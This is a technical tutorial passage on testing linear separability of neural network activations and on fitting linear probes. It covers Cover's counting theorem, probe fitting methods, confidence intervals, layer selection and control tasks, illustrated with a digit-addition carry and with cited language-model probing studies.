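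None of these methods measures how far a non-separable sample is from being separable. Kuchelmeister (2024), in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, notes that finding the hyperplane with the fewest errors is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method is known. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, propose a one-sided measure. They keep every example of a target class on one side of a hyperplane and find the smallest number of examples from the other class that must remain on that side. The score is 1 minus that number divided by the size of the target class, so a score of 1 means that the classes are separable. For the sum bit, a plane that keeps all four odd corners on one side must also keep three of the four even corners there, so the score is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

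### Scaling and rounding

In exact arithmetic, rescaling the units cannot change whether a sample is separable. Wei and colleagues prove this for any affine map (a linear map plus a constant) that keeps different activations different. A researcher can therefore standardize each unit, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, to make the problem easier to solve. Rescaling does change the margin, so margins are comparable only under the same scaling.

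Dividing each activation by its own length can change whether a sample is separable, because the divisor varies from input to input. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives an example from a toy transformer with layer normalization, which rescales each activation in this way. Before the normalization, no hyperplane separates true statements from false ones, and four samples are enough to prove this. After it, a hyperplane does separate them, provided that true and false activations originally had different lengths. The result of a separability test can therefore depend on whether the researcher records activations before or after this step.

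Rounding can also destroy separability. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. Suppose a unit holds the sum of two three-digit numbers. bfloat16 cannot represent 999 and rounds it to 1000, so a sum that doesn't carry into the thousands becomes identical to one that does. This loss of separability is a property of the network if the network itself computes in bfloat16, but an artefact if the researcher converted the activations to save disk space.

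Solvers also introduce rounding errors, so their output is worth checking in higher precision. A hyperplane can be checked by recomputing every score and confirming its sign. A certificate can be checked by recomputing the two averages. If a gap remains between them, the margin can be at most half that gap. If a solver stops with a numerical warning, it hasn't determined whether the sample is separable, so the researcher shouldn't record the sample as non-separable.

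### When a positive result is empty

A wide layer can separate a small sample under almost any labels, as noted earlier, and a count that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how small the sample has to be. Kuchelmeister traces the underlying geometry back to Ludwig Schläfli in the nineteenth century. Let D be the number of free parameters of the hyperplane, which is the number of units plus one for the constant b. Suppose the n points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane passes through more than D − 1 of them. Then the share of the 2ⁿ possible labellings that are separable is

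2^(1−n) · Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k from 0 to D − 1,

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1.

The formula comes from adding the points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the new set. It extends to two if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one free parameter. If L(n, D) is the number of separable labellings, then

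L(n+1, D) = L(n, D) + L(n, D−1),

which is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle. Four points in a plane (D = 3) have 14 separable labellings out of 16 when no three lie on a line. At the corners of a square, the missing two are the exclusive-or and its opposite.

The share is also the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than D heads. For a layer of 128 units, D is 129, which gives these values:

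| Number of points | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| 129 or fewer | 1 |
| 200 | 0.99998 |
| 258 | 0.5 |
| 400 | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

Random labelings of n points in D dimensions go from nearly always separable to nearly never separable around n = 2D. For a 128-unit layer, that is 256 points, and single-column decimal addition has only 100 distinct inputs. If their activations are in general position, a hyperplane can split them into any two groups, including the sums that carry and those that don't.

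Cover's formula treats all labellings as equally likely, but rare labels are easier to separate than it suggests. Suppose only one sum in 10,000 has some property, and the 128 units vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The activation for that sum then has a length of about √128, or 11.3. The other 9,999 activations extend only about 4 in that direction, so a hyperplane can separate it from the rest. In random sums, a carry that runs through many columns is a rare label of this kind.

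### Subspaces and clusters

Points in general position have the largest possible number of separable labellings, and other arrangements often have far fewer. For example, Cover's formula with D = 4 and n = 8 gives 128 separable labellings out of 256, but the full adder's eight inputs have only 104, because they are the corners of a cube and four of them lie on each face.

If the activations lie in a subspace, D depends on the dimension of the subspace, not the number of units. For example, a layer might copy two digits using ten units each, with exactly one unit on in each group. Its activations vary in only 18 independent directions, so D is 19. At most a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the possible labellings of the 100 digit pairs is separable. The carry is one of these labellings because the layer contains both digits, not because of the layer's dimension.

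In a real network, the activations rarely lie exactly in a subspace. Small variations in the remaining directions can put the 100 points back in general position. Every labelling is then separable again, though mostly with tiny margins.

Yousef (2019), in *Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers*, discusses an early leukaemia study that used 50 genes to distinguish two forms of the disease in 38 patients and reported perfect accuracy for many different classifiers. With 38 points and 51 free parameters, every labelling is separable if the points are in general position. But the genes were strongly correlated, so the effective dimension was probably much lower, and the classifiers also did well on 34 new patients. Yousef concludes that the result was very unlikely to be a geometrical coincidence, but that the researchers should have measured the dimension.

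When activations form tight clusters, the number to adjust in Cover's formula is n rather than D. Suppose a researcher records 10,000 longer sums and finds the carry out of the units column separable in a 128-unit layer. By Cover's formula with n = 10,000, this would almost never happen by chance. But if the activations depend almost entirely on the two units digits, they form 100 tight clusters, and all the sums in a cluster have the same label. In that case n should be 100, and the clusters might have been separable however they were labeled.

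Wide clusters are harder to separate because the whole cluster, not just its centre, must lie on one side of the hyperplane. In an extreme case, each of the 100 clusters is an infinite line in its own direction. The hyperplane must run parallel to a line to keep it on one side, so each cluster removes one free parameter, leaving 29 of the 129. Only about one labelling in 100,000 is then separable. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (Chung, 2017) develops the theory for intermediate cases and finds that the clusters' effective radius and effective dimension determine how many of them a hyperplane can separate.

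### Separability across the layers of language models

In *RAPTOR*, a study of how to fit linear probes, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the training data were separable at 28 layers for each of six datasets. The labels included whether a statement about a city was true and whether a headline was sarcastic. At each layer, they trained soft-margin SVMs with C set to 10⁴, 10⁶ and 10⁸, and counted the data as separable if any of the three made no errors. By this test, 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer (90.5%) were separable. A perceptron limited to 2,000 passes through the data reached zero errors in 144.

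Gao and colleagues treat the test as a diagnostic rather than conclusive proof because a notable fraction of the runs gave convergence warnings. The warnings matter mainly for the 16 failures, which a better solver might have separated. A hyperplane that makes no errors separates the sample even if the solver hasn't finished, so the 152 successes are best read as a minimum.

We also learn little about the labels from the high number of separable layers. Gao and colleagues describe a setting with about as many units as examples, or more, where Cover's formula would lead us to expect most labelings to be separable. The probes' accuracy on held-out examples supports this reading. The training data were separable at 24 of 28 layers for the dataset of general-knowledge claims and at 26 of 28 for the dataset about cities. Yet at the best layer of each of six models, the probe's held-out accuracy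 was only 72–75% on the general-knowledge claims, compared with 99–100% on the cities dataset.

### Where the exact test is useful

The test is most informative when the sample contains every possible input. A network that adds two two-digit numbers has 10,000 possible digit combinations, few enough for the linear program to handle. If a hyperplane separates a 128-unit layer's activations for all the combinations that carry out of the tens column from those for all the combinations that don't, it is correct on every input the network can receive, so it doesn't need to generalize to new ones. If a language model is given the same additions as prompts, the result holds only for the wording used in those prompts.

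Proving that a sample is non-separable is useful even when the sample is small, because the result still holds however many inputs are added. A separable sample may become non-separable as it grows. In Hajnal's smaller test set, all 45 pairs of digits were separable, including the seven that failed on the training set. High dimension alone doesn't explain this, because even for the smallest pair, with 1,850 images and 785 free parameters, fewer than one in a billion possible labellings would be separable. The digits do differ in their pixels, but the test set's roughly 2,000 images per pair didn't include enough difficult ones to show that the classes in those seven pairs overlap.

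A certificate can also help find mistakes in the data. If the sample would be separable without a single mislabelled sum, every certificate must give that sum a positive weight. The researcher can then check the sums with positive weight by hand.

When nearly every labelling is separable, the margin can still distinguish a real label from an arbitrary one. Chung gives a formula by the physicist Elizabeth Gardner for random points with random labels. If each of N units varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the largest number n of points that a hyperplane can typically separate with margin κ satisfies

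n/N = 1 / ∫ (t + κ)² φ(t) dt, integrated from −κ to infinity,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The formula is exact only for very large n and N. For 128 units, it gives a typical margin of about 0.66 with 100 points and 0.16 with 200. By comparison, if one standardized unit held the carry out of the units column and nothing else, its two values would be 2.01 apart, so the margin would be at least 1.0.

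Real activations are not independent random numbers, so the researcher should measure the comparison margin directly by shuffling the labels and refitting the hard-margin SVM on the same activations many times. For the carry out of the units column, the shuffle should assign one label to each pair of units digits, so that all sums with the same units digits share a label. If r of m shuffles give a margin at least as large as the margin with the real labels, the p-value is (r + 1)/(m + 1).

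A low p-value shows that the layer separates the carry better than it separates an arbitrary division of the digit pairs. Other labels that depend on the size of the digits, such as whether the units digits add up to at least 9, could pass the same test. It therefore helps to compute the margin for totals of at least 8, 9, 11 and 12 as well. If the margin is clearly largest at 10, the layer treats the carry differently from neighbouring thresholds, which would not be expected if it represented only the size of the total.

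## Fitting a linear probe and stating its uncertainty

If one hyperplane separates a sample, many others usually do too, and they classify some new inputs differently. If none does, every hyperplane misclassifies part of the sample. In either case, a researcher testing whether the carry is readable has to choose a hyperplane by some rule, test it on inputs not used to fit it, and work out how far the score could be off.

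### Three ways to fit

The simplest rule sets w to the difference of class means, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation with a carry and μ₀ is the average without one. The threshold usually lies halfway between the two averages.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes into account how activations vary within a class. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair of units, measured around the average of the activation's own class. The LDA direction is

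w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which activations of the same class vary a lot. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. But a layer often has more units than the researcher has examples, in which case Σ has no inverse. Researchers usually add a constant λ to each variance to fix this, which gives w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. As λ grows, the direction of w approaches that of the mean difference, Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, vary λ to move between the covariance-corrected direction and the mean difference.

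Logistic regression converts the score w·x + b into a probability of a carry, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), and chooses w and b to minimize

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the n training examples and yᵢ is +1 or −1. The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The second is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. On separable data the penalty is essential, because without it, doubling the w and b of a separating hyperplane always lowers the loss and no finite solution is best.

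The strength of the penalty also affects the probe's direction. On separable data, the probe approaches the maximum-margin hyperplane as the penalty goes to zero. As the penalty grows, the direction approaches that of the mean difference Δμ, because the loss falls fastest in that direction at w = 0 and the penalty keeps w close to 0. The mean-difference probe is therefore better thought of as the most heavily regularized probe, although *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) treats it as unregularized and compares it with a logistic probe to isolate the effect of the penalty.

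### Two units with correlated noise

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels that also applies to two units and a carry. Unit 1 averages 1.5 when there is a carry and −1.5 when there isn't. Unit 2 averages 0 in both cases, so by itself it contains no information about the carry. Within each class, the units have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, so anything unrelated to the carry that raises unit 1 tends to lower unit 2.

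The mean difference is (3, 0), so it gives unit 2 no weight. The LDA direction is proportional to (1, 2), which gives unit 2 twice the weight of unit 1. Unit 2 is useful because it measures the noise in unit 1, so much of that noise cancels in the score x₁ + 2x₂. The variance within a class falls from 1.02 to 1.02 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.42, while the gap between the class averages stays at 3.

| Fit | Direction | Angle from the mean difference | Accuracy |
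|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | (1, 2) | 63° | 99.0% |
| LDA with λ = 0.585, the average variance | (1, 0.41) | 22° | 95.3% |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0° | 93.1% |

With unlimited data from these two clouds and no penalty, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA. On real samples the directions differ because LDA uses every activation to compute the averages and covariances, whereas activations already far on the correct side of the boundary have little effect on logistic regression.

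The differences between methods can be large in language models. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions in the developer's system message and the user's message, and probed for which one it would follow. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for LDA. The average absolute cosine between the mean difference and the LDA direction was only 0.022, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same line. The average for two random directions in a space of that size is about 0.012.

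### Why the weights are not a map

A researcher who ranked the two units by their LDA weights would wrongly conclude that unit 2 holds most of the information about the carry, when it holds none. A unit can receive a large weight because it picks up the signal or because it helps cancel the noise, and the weights alone don't show which.

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter and distinguish it from the pattern, which describes how strongly each unit varies with the extracted signal. For a single probe, the pattern is proportional to

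a = Σₓw,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the activations with the classes pooled. Each entry is the covariance between one unit and the probe's score. In the example, pooling raises the variance of unit 1 to 1.02 + 2.25 = 3.27, so the pattern is

(3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0),

which correctly leaves out unit 2. For LDA, the pattern always points along the mean difference.

Penalizing a probe's weights only partly helps them match the signal's true pattern. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels containing a known signal, a stronger distractor and noise. The weights of an unpenalized logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. An L2 penalty raised this to 0.76, and a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero raised it to 0.65. Converting the same weights into patterns gave correlations of 0.96 or more in every case.

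A pattern shows only which units vary with the score. In a network that copies its input, for example, the units for a large operand digit would appear in the carry's pattern because large digits and carries are correlated.

### Prediction, description and intervention

LDA or logistic regression with a well-chosen penalty is normally the better choice for prediction, because both can cancel noise. The mean difference or the pattern is the right vector for describing how the two classes differ.

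The mean difference is a safer starting point for steering than the LDA direction. In the example, suppose a researcher wants to raise the LDA score of the average non-carry activation, (−1.5, 0), to that of the average carry activation. Adding (3, 0) moves it exactly onto the carry average. Adding the shorter vector (0.6, 1.2), which points along the LDA direction, produces the same score but moves the activation to (−0.9, 1.2). Unit 1 is then still on the non-carry side, and unit 2 is three standard deviations above its average in either class. The probe classifies this activation as a carry, but later layers receive an activation that the network almost never produces.

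Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three language models with directions for truthfulness and sentiment. They compared directions at the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text, so that no direction could appear to steer better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the mean difference as those that probed best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference itself, although this advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and steering texts matched.

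Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that steering with the LDA direction, their best separator, raised the share of responses that followed the system's instruction from 13.2% to only 15.6%. Steering with the average of four logistic directions, each fitted to a different kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. A direction that separates the classes well can therefore steer poorly, but this comparison left out the mean difference, so it doesn't establish which direction steers best.

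### Choices that move the score

The penalty strength is probably the most neglected choice. Gao and colleagues compared probe fits on six language models and six datasets, with the layer chosen on validation data. Logistic regression with a tuned penalty averaged 86.6% on test data, about 3 points more than with a fixed penalty of λ = 1/n (the default in the Python library scikit-learn) and 4 points more than the mean difference. On the dataset of general-knowledge claims, the mean difference scored higher than the default logistic regression in all six models, but tuning the penalty reversed the order.

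Tuning also made the direction more stable. When Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of the training data and refitted, the average cosine between the resulting directions was typically 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. The mean difference was even more stable, as one would expect of an average.

The effect of a penalty on the probe's weights depends on the scale of the units. If a unit's values are ten times smaller, it needs ten times the weight to have the same effect, and the penalty on it is a hundred times larger. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance of about 0.01 per unit in a Llama model and 4,000–7,000 in a Gemma model. Standardizing each unit solves this problem, provided the means and standard deviations come only from the training data. Otherwise the test set influences the fit.

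Standardizing can also do harm when a later step depends on variance. Some researchers reduce the activations to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, before fitting the probe. In the two-unit example, a probe on the first component alone would get 92.6% without standardization and 71% with it, because standardizing scales up unit 2 until the shared noise dominates that component. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, standardizes and then keeps 16 components, but also reports results for 4 to 64 to show that the findings don't depend on that number.

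The threshold matters most when one class is rare. Suppose only 10% of the sums in the example carry, and the probe uses unit 1 alone. With the threshold halfway between the class averages, the probe classifies 93.1% of each class correctly. Moving the threshold towards the carry average until errors are fewest raises accuracy to 96.5%, but the probe then detects only 77% of the carries, and balanced accuracy falls to 88%. AUROC is 0.98 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen. Giving rare examples more weight during the fit has much the same effect as moving the threshold back.

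It is therefore worth reporting accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC together. Kazei trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. Since 73.2% of the examples were wrong answers, a probe could reach that accuracy by always predicting "wrong". The balanced accuracy of 0.874 and AUROC of 0.944 show that Kazei's probe did not do this. A high AUROC with poor accuracy usually means that the probe's direction separates the two classes well but its threshold is misplaced.

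*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) uses linear probes but also measures manifold capacity, which avoids the choices involved in training a probe. The method projects the activations onto random subspaces and estimates N*, the smallest dimension at which the two classes typically remain separable. The capacity is 2/N*. As a model worked through a logic problem, the capacity for each intermediate result rose sharply just before the model wrote it and then fell, while probe accuracy stayed high. Because the capacity calculation holds out no examples, it measures how separable the sample is, not how well a probe would predict new inputs.

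### Error bars

A probe that gets 180 of 200 test examples right has an accuracy of 90%, but another 200 examples would give a slightly different number. If the examples are independent, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.021,

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, or ±4 points. This formula breaks down near 100%, where it gives an interval of zero width. If a probe makes no errors on n examples, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 200 correct answers out of 200 are compatible with an accuracy of 98.5%.

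Examples that share an operand pair or a source text aren't independent. Suppose the 200 test prompts are 40 sums, each in five wordings. If the probe gets all five wordings of a sum right or all five wrong, there are really only 40 results, and the interval widens to ±9 points. In general, n examples in groups of size m are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the probe's results within a group. With ρ = 0.5, the 200 prompts are worth 67, for an interval of ±7 points. The problem gets worse when the groups are large. If a researcher holds out 20 pairs of units digits and builds 10,000 test sums from them, the result may be little more precise than 20 examples, which at 90% accuracy means ±13 points.

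The five wordings of each sum form a group, which has to stay together both when the data is split and when the error bar is computed. The usual method for the error bar is a group bootstrap. The researcher randomly draws 40 sums from the original 40, allowing repeats, keeps all five wordings of each, and recomputes the accuracy. After this is repeated several thousand times, the middle 95% of the accuracies give the interval. The same procedure works for balanced accuracy and AUROC. The interval doesn't include the variation from training on different data, because the fitted probe stays fixed throughout.

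Other measures of spread can be mistaken for confidence intervals. Kazei refitted the probe on 30 random subsamples with equal class sizes and reported the lowest and highest results. Kazei calls this a range because it shows how much the result depends on which of the existing questions are sampled, not how much it would change with new questions. The standard deviation across five cross-validation folds has a similar weakness, since any two of the five probes share most of their training data.

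When two probes run on the same test examples, the researcher should compare them example by example, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is unlikely to be noise. Suppose one scores 90% and the other 85% on 200 independent examples, so their intervals overlap. If the first probe alone is right on 14 examples and the second alone on 4, equally good probes would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time.

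### What a permutation test rules out

A permutation test checks whether a probe could have scored this well by chance. It works like the shuffling test for the margin but uses the probe's held-out score instead, and it should also keep one label per group. The test has to repeat the whole procedure for each shuffle, including the choice of penalty and layer.

Shuffling the labels breaks their connection to everything else, including the confounds, so a low p-value is evidence only that the activations are related to the labels in some way. If a layer encodes the units digit of just one of the two numbers being added, a probe can predict the carry out of the units column with 75% accuracy, which would easily pass the test on a few hundred sums. A probe that recognizes which benchmark a question came from would also pass if the benchmark correlates with the label.

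In the instruction-conflict study by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the probe reached an accuracy of 0.97. Accuracy fell to about 0.50 with shuffled labels, so the probe's result was not luck. (They used only three shuffles, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, but a gap this wide leaves little doubt.) However, a classifier reached 0.80 using only the type of conflict, the style of the two prompts and which instruction came from the system. Most of the probe's improvement over 0.50 could therefore be achieved without the activations. The shuffled result also confirms that accuracy was measured on held-out data. A probe with about 4,000 weights could fit most shuffled labellings of 5,000 training examples perfectly, so accuracy on the training data would have stayed high.

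### Choosing a layer

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they choose the layer using the same data they use to compute the reported score, that score is too high. Suppose no layer encodes the variable, and the test set has 200 examples, half from each class. Each layer's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points. If the accuracies of 29 layers were independent, the highest would average about 57%.

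Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the bias is usually smaller than it would be if layers were independent. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured it by comparing the peak accuracy over 12 layers with the accuracy at a layer chosen on other data. The average difference was between 0.1 and 1.9 points, depending on the task. Kazei, who takes the peak over 29 layers, warns that margins of a couple of points over a baseline could come from this selection alone. A bias of this size hardly matters for a probe with 97% accuracy, but it can account for all of a small effect. The bias is much larger when one picks the best of thousands of single units.

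Nested validation removes it:

1. Divide the groups into five folds and set one aside.
2. Cross-validate every layer and penalty within the other four folds, and choose the best combination.
3. Refit the probe on all four folds with that combination, and score it once on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat until each fold has been set aside once, and average the five scores.

Different folds may select different layers, so the average score across folds estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, rather than how well a probe on any one layer works.

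Choosing the layer on the training data and reporting results on separate test sets takes less computation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, with cross-validation that keeps matched pairs together. It selects the layer with a mean-difference probe because that is quick to compute, but the best layer for one method needn't be the best for another. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at layer 14 for the mean difference, 20 for logistic regression and 26 for LDA. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and picked the best probe from each dataset by its AUROC on a single further dataset. This selection inflates the scores on that further dataset, so only the later tests on other data are fair.

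When many layers reach the maximum score, none is best, and the layer a researcher reports depends on how the code breaks ties. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 1 at every depth of two small language models when the texts in each pair differed only in the words that marked the bias. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) says it breaks ties by choosing the earlier layer and the larger penalty, but many papers don't state a rule. In a network that copies its input digits forward, the carry from adding them is perfectly readable at every layer, so one tie rule would place it at the first layer and another at the last.

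A better summary is the set of layers whose scores are too close to the peak to tell apart. Kazei reports all layers within one standard deviation of the best. When the variable was whether a model answers obscure questions correctly, this range covered nearly the whole network, so the peak gives no information about depth. For refusals, accuracy rose steadily and peaked at the last layer. This conflicts with the advice in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* to avoid the last layer, which was never the best in that paper's harder datasets. The best depth depends on the variable and the model, so a rule of thumb from one study can't replace a properly validated scan of the layers.

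## Baselines that show what a probe's score is worth

Suppose a probe predicts the carry with 97% accuracy. Some or all of that accuracy may come from the probe rather than the network, because the probe has its own weights and could have learned from labelled examples which digits carry. A probe might also score 97% on the activations of an untrained network, or on the digits themselves. Comparing the score with chance can't rule out these possibilities, so researchers use other baselines.

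### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe predicts which of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adjective", a word has in its sentence. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. They drew the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones. Nothing in the network's training could have taught it these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. The result is a measure of the probe:

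probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang took activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings (vectors that represent individual words). They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which are small neural networks with one or more hidden layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Probe selectivity |
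|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probes beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. They could therefore have memorized words in the real task, though this doesn't prove that they did. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of their ability to memorize and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a popular way to restrain a probe, but it mostly failed to raise the multilayer probes' selectivity on this task.

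### A control task for the carry

For the carry out of the units column, a pair of units digits takes the place of a word. The researcher assigns each of the 100 pairs a fixed bit by coin toss. Every sum whose addends end in 7 and 5 then has the same control label, whatever the other digits are.

This control is informative only if the training and test sums share digit pairs. If they don't, the control labels in the test set are coin tosses that have no connection to the training data, so every probe scores 50% on average, however good it is at memorizing. Probe selectivity is then just the carry accuracy minus 50 points. (With 20 held-out pairs, a single set of tosses can easily give 40% or 60%, so it helps to average over several sets.)

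Hewitt and Liang give the general ceiling on control accuracy as the share of test examples whose type also occurs in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. The 192 training sums in Dalton's study would cover about 85% of the digit pairs, so a probe that memorized every training pair could reach only about 93% on the control. The researcher therefore needs two train-test splits. One keeps the test digit pairs out of training, to show whether the carry can be read on new pairs. The other uses the same digit pairs in training and testing, and both accuracies in the selectivity formula should come from this split.

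A related mistake is to give each example its own random label. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a study of when a language model settles on its answer, an attention probe, which combines activations from many tokens, predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with 87.98% accuracy, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe. The paper also reports that an attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, and concludes that the real probe was decoding information instead of computing the answer. The random-label result supports that conclusion only if a probe could have learned the random labels. If each question had its own label and the test questions were new, any probe would have scored at chance.

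### Why low selectivity can mislead

The same carry code can have high or low selectivity depending on what else the layer contains. Suppose a probe is trained on all 100 digit pairs and tested on sums that use the same pairs, and the activations depend only on the units digits.

| Layer | Carry | Control | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit equal to the carry | 100% | 56% | 44 |
| Ten units per digit, exactly one of them on | 100% | 68% | 32 |
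| 128 units, with the 100 pairs in general position | 100% | 100% | 0 |

On the first layer, the probe can give only one answer for all the pairs that carry and one for all the others, so it does slightly better than chance by following the majority in each group. On the second, a least-squares probe has 19 free parameters to fit 100 random bits. On the third, a hyperplane can separate the pairs however they are labelled, by Cover's theorem. But the third layer could include the unit that makes up the first, along with 127 unrelated ones, so zero selectivity doesn't show that a layer lacks the carry.

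Selectivity also depends on the choice of type, even when the network and probe stay the same. In the full adder's hidden layer, where h₂ equals the carry-out, assigning a random bit to each value of s gives a control accuracy of 100% and a selectivity of 0. Assigning a random bit to each of the eight inputs gives an average control accuracy of 81% and a selectivity of 19 points, because inputs with the same s have the same activations and the probe cannot distinguish them.

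Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into this problem with the language model GPT-2. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which learns a sequence of vectors to place before the input so that the model itself outputs the tag. They ran each method on the trained model and on a copy with random weights.

| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: control | Random: real tags | Random: control |
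|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Prompting is the least selective method on the trained model, as measured by the control task, at 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8 for the other two. But on the random model, its score on the real tags is barely above the 12.6% that comes from always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. All three control scores fell sharply when the weights were random, so the trained network must have contributed to them, probably because its activations make it easy to identify the word, which a probe must do to memorize the control labels. Selectivity therefore depends on both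 the probe and the layer, and comparing two probes on one layer is safer than comparing two layers.

Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe had slightly lower accuracy on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy may come from probes that identify the word itself. That is possible, but a layer that lost some information about word identity would gain selectivity even if its encoding of part of speech did not change.

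Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and for its lexeme, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share. Selectivity was 0.4–0.6 for inflection and close to zero for the lexeme. They took this to suggest that surface correlations explain most of the high lexeme accuracy in early layers. However, a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so a probe can do the real task, like the control task, largely by memorizing the label for each word. Selectivity for the lexeme would therefore probably be low however well the network represented lexemes.

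Selectivity also depends on training time. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) reports 96% on real tags and 63% on control tags for a multilayer probe on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. That is a selectivity of 33 points, far above Hewitt and Liang's 4.5 for a multilayer probe. But Starace and colleagues trained on the control task for only as many steps as the real task had needed. Memorizing random tags usually takes longer, so some of the gap may exist because the control probe had not finished learning.

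### Controls for position

A control task can also target one specific shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use one for a variable defined on the tokens of a model's written reasoning. They copied the activation at each token into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly, and "failed" otherwise. A linear probe predicted this label for questions it had not been trained on, with an average AUROC over 25 tasks of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

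Earlier tokens recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance just by detecting how far along the text a token is. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on two kinds of altered labels:

- The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label, fixed across questions, and keeps the overall share of "recovering" labels. A probe can learn it only by identifying the position.
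- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer depend on the question.

The average AUROC on the origin control was 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen, so the activations contain some information about position. On the within-position control it was only 0.55 and 0.53. Differences in success rate between positions therefore account for little of the real probes' score. The real probe beat the within-position control in all 50 combinations of model and task, although its AUROC was only 0.52 for Qwen on causal judgement.

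Neither control rules out a probe that detects easy questions. If most activations from an easy question recover the answer, such a probe would score well on the real labels, and the shuffle would remove its advantage along with any other signal that depends on the question. Computing the AUROC separately within each question would test for this.

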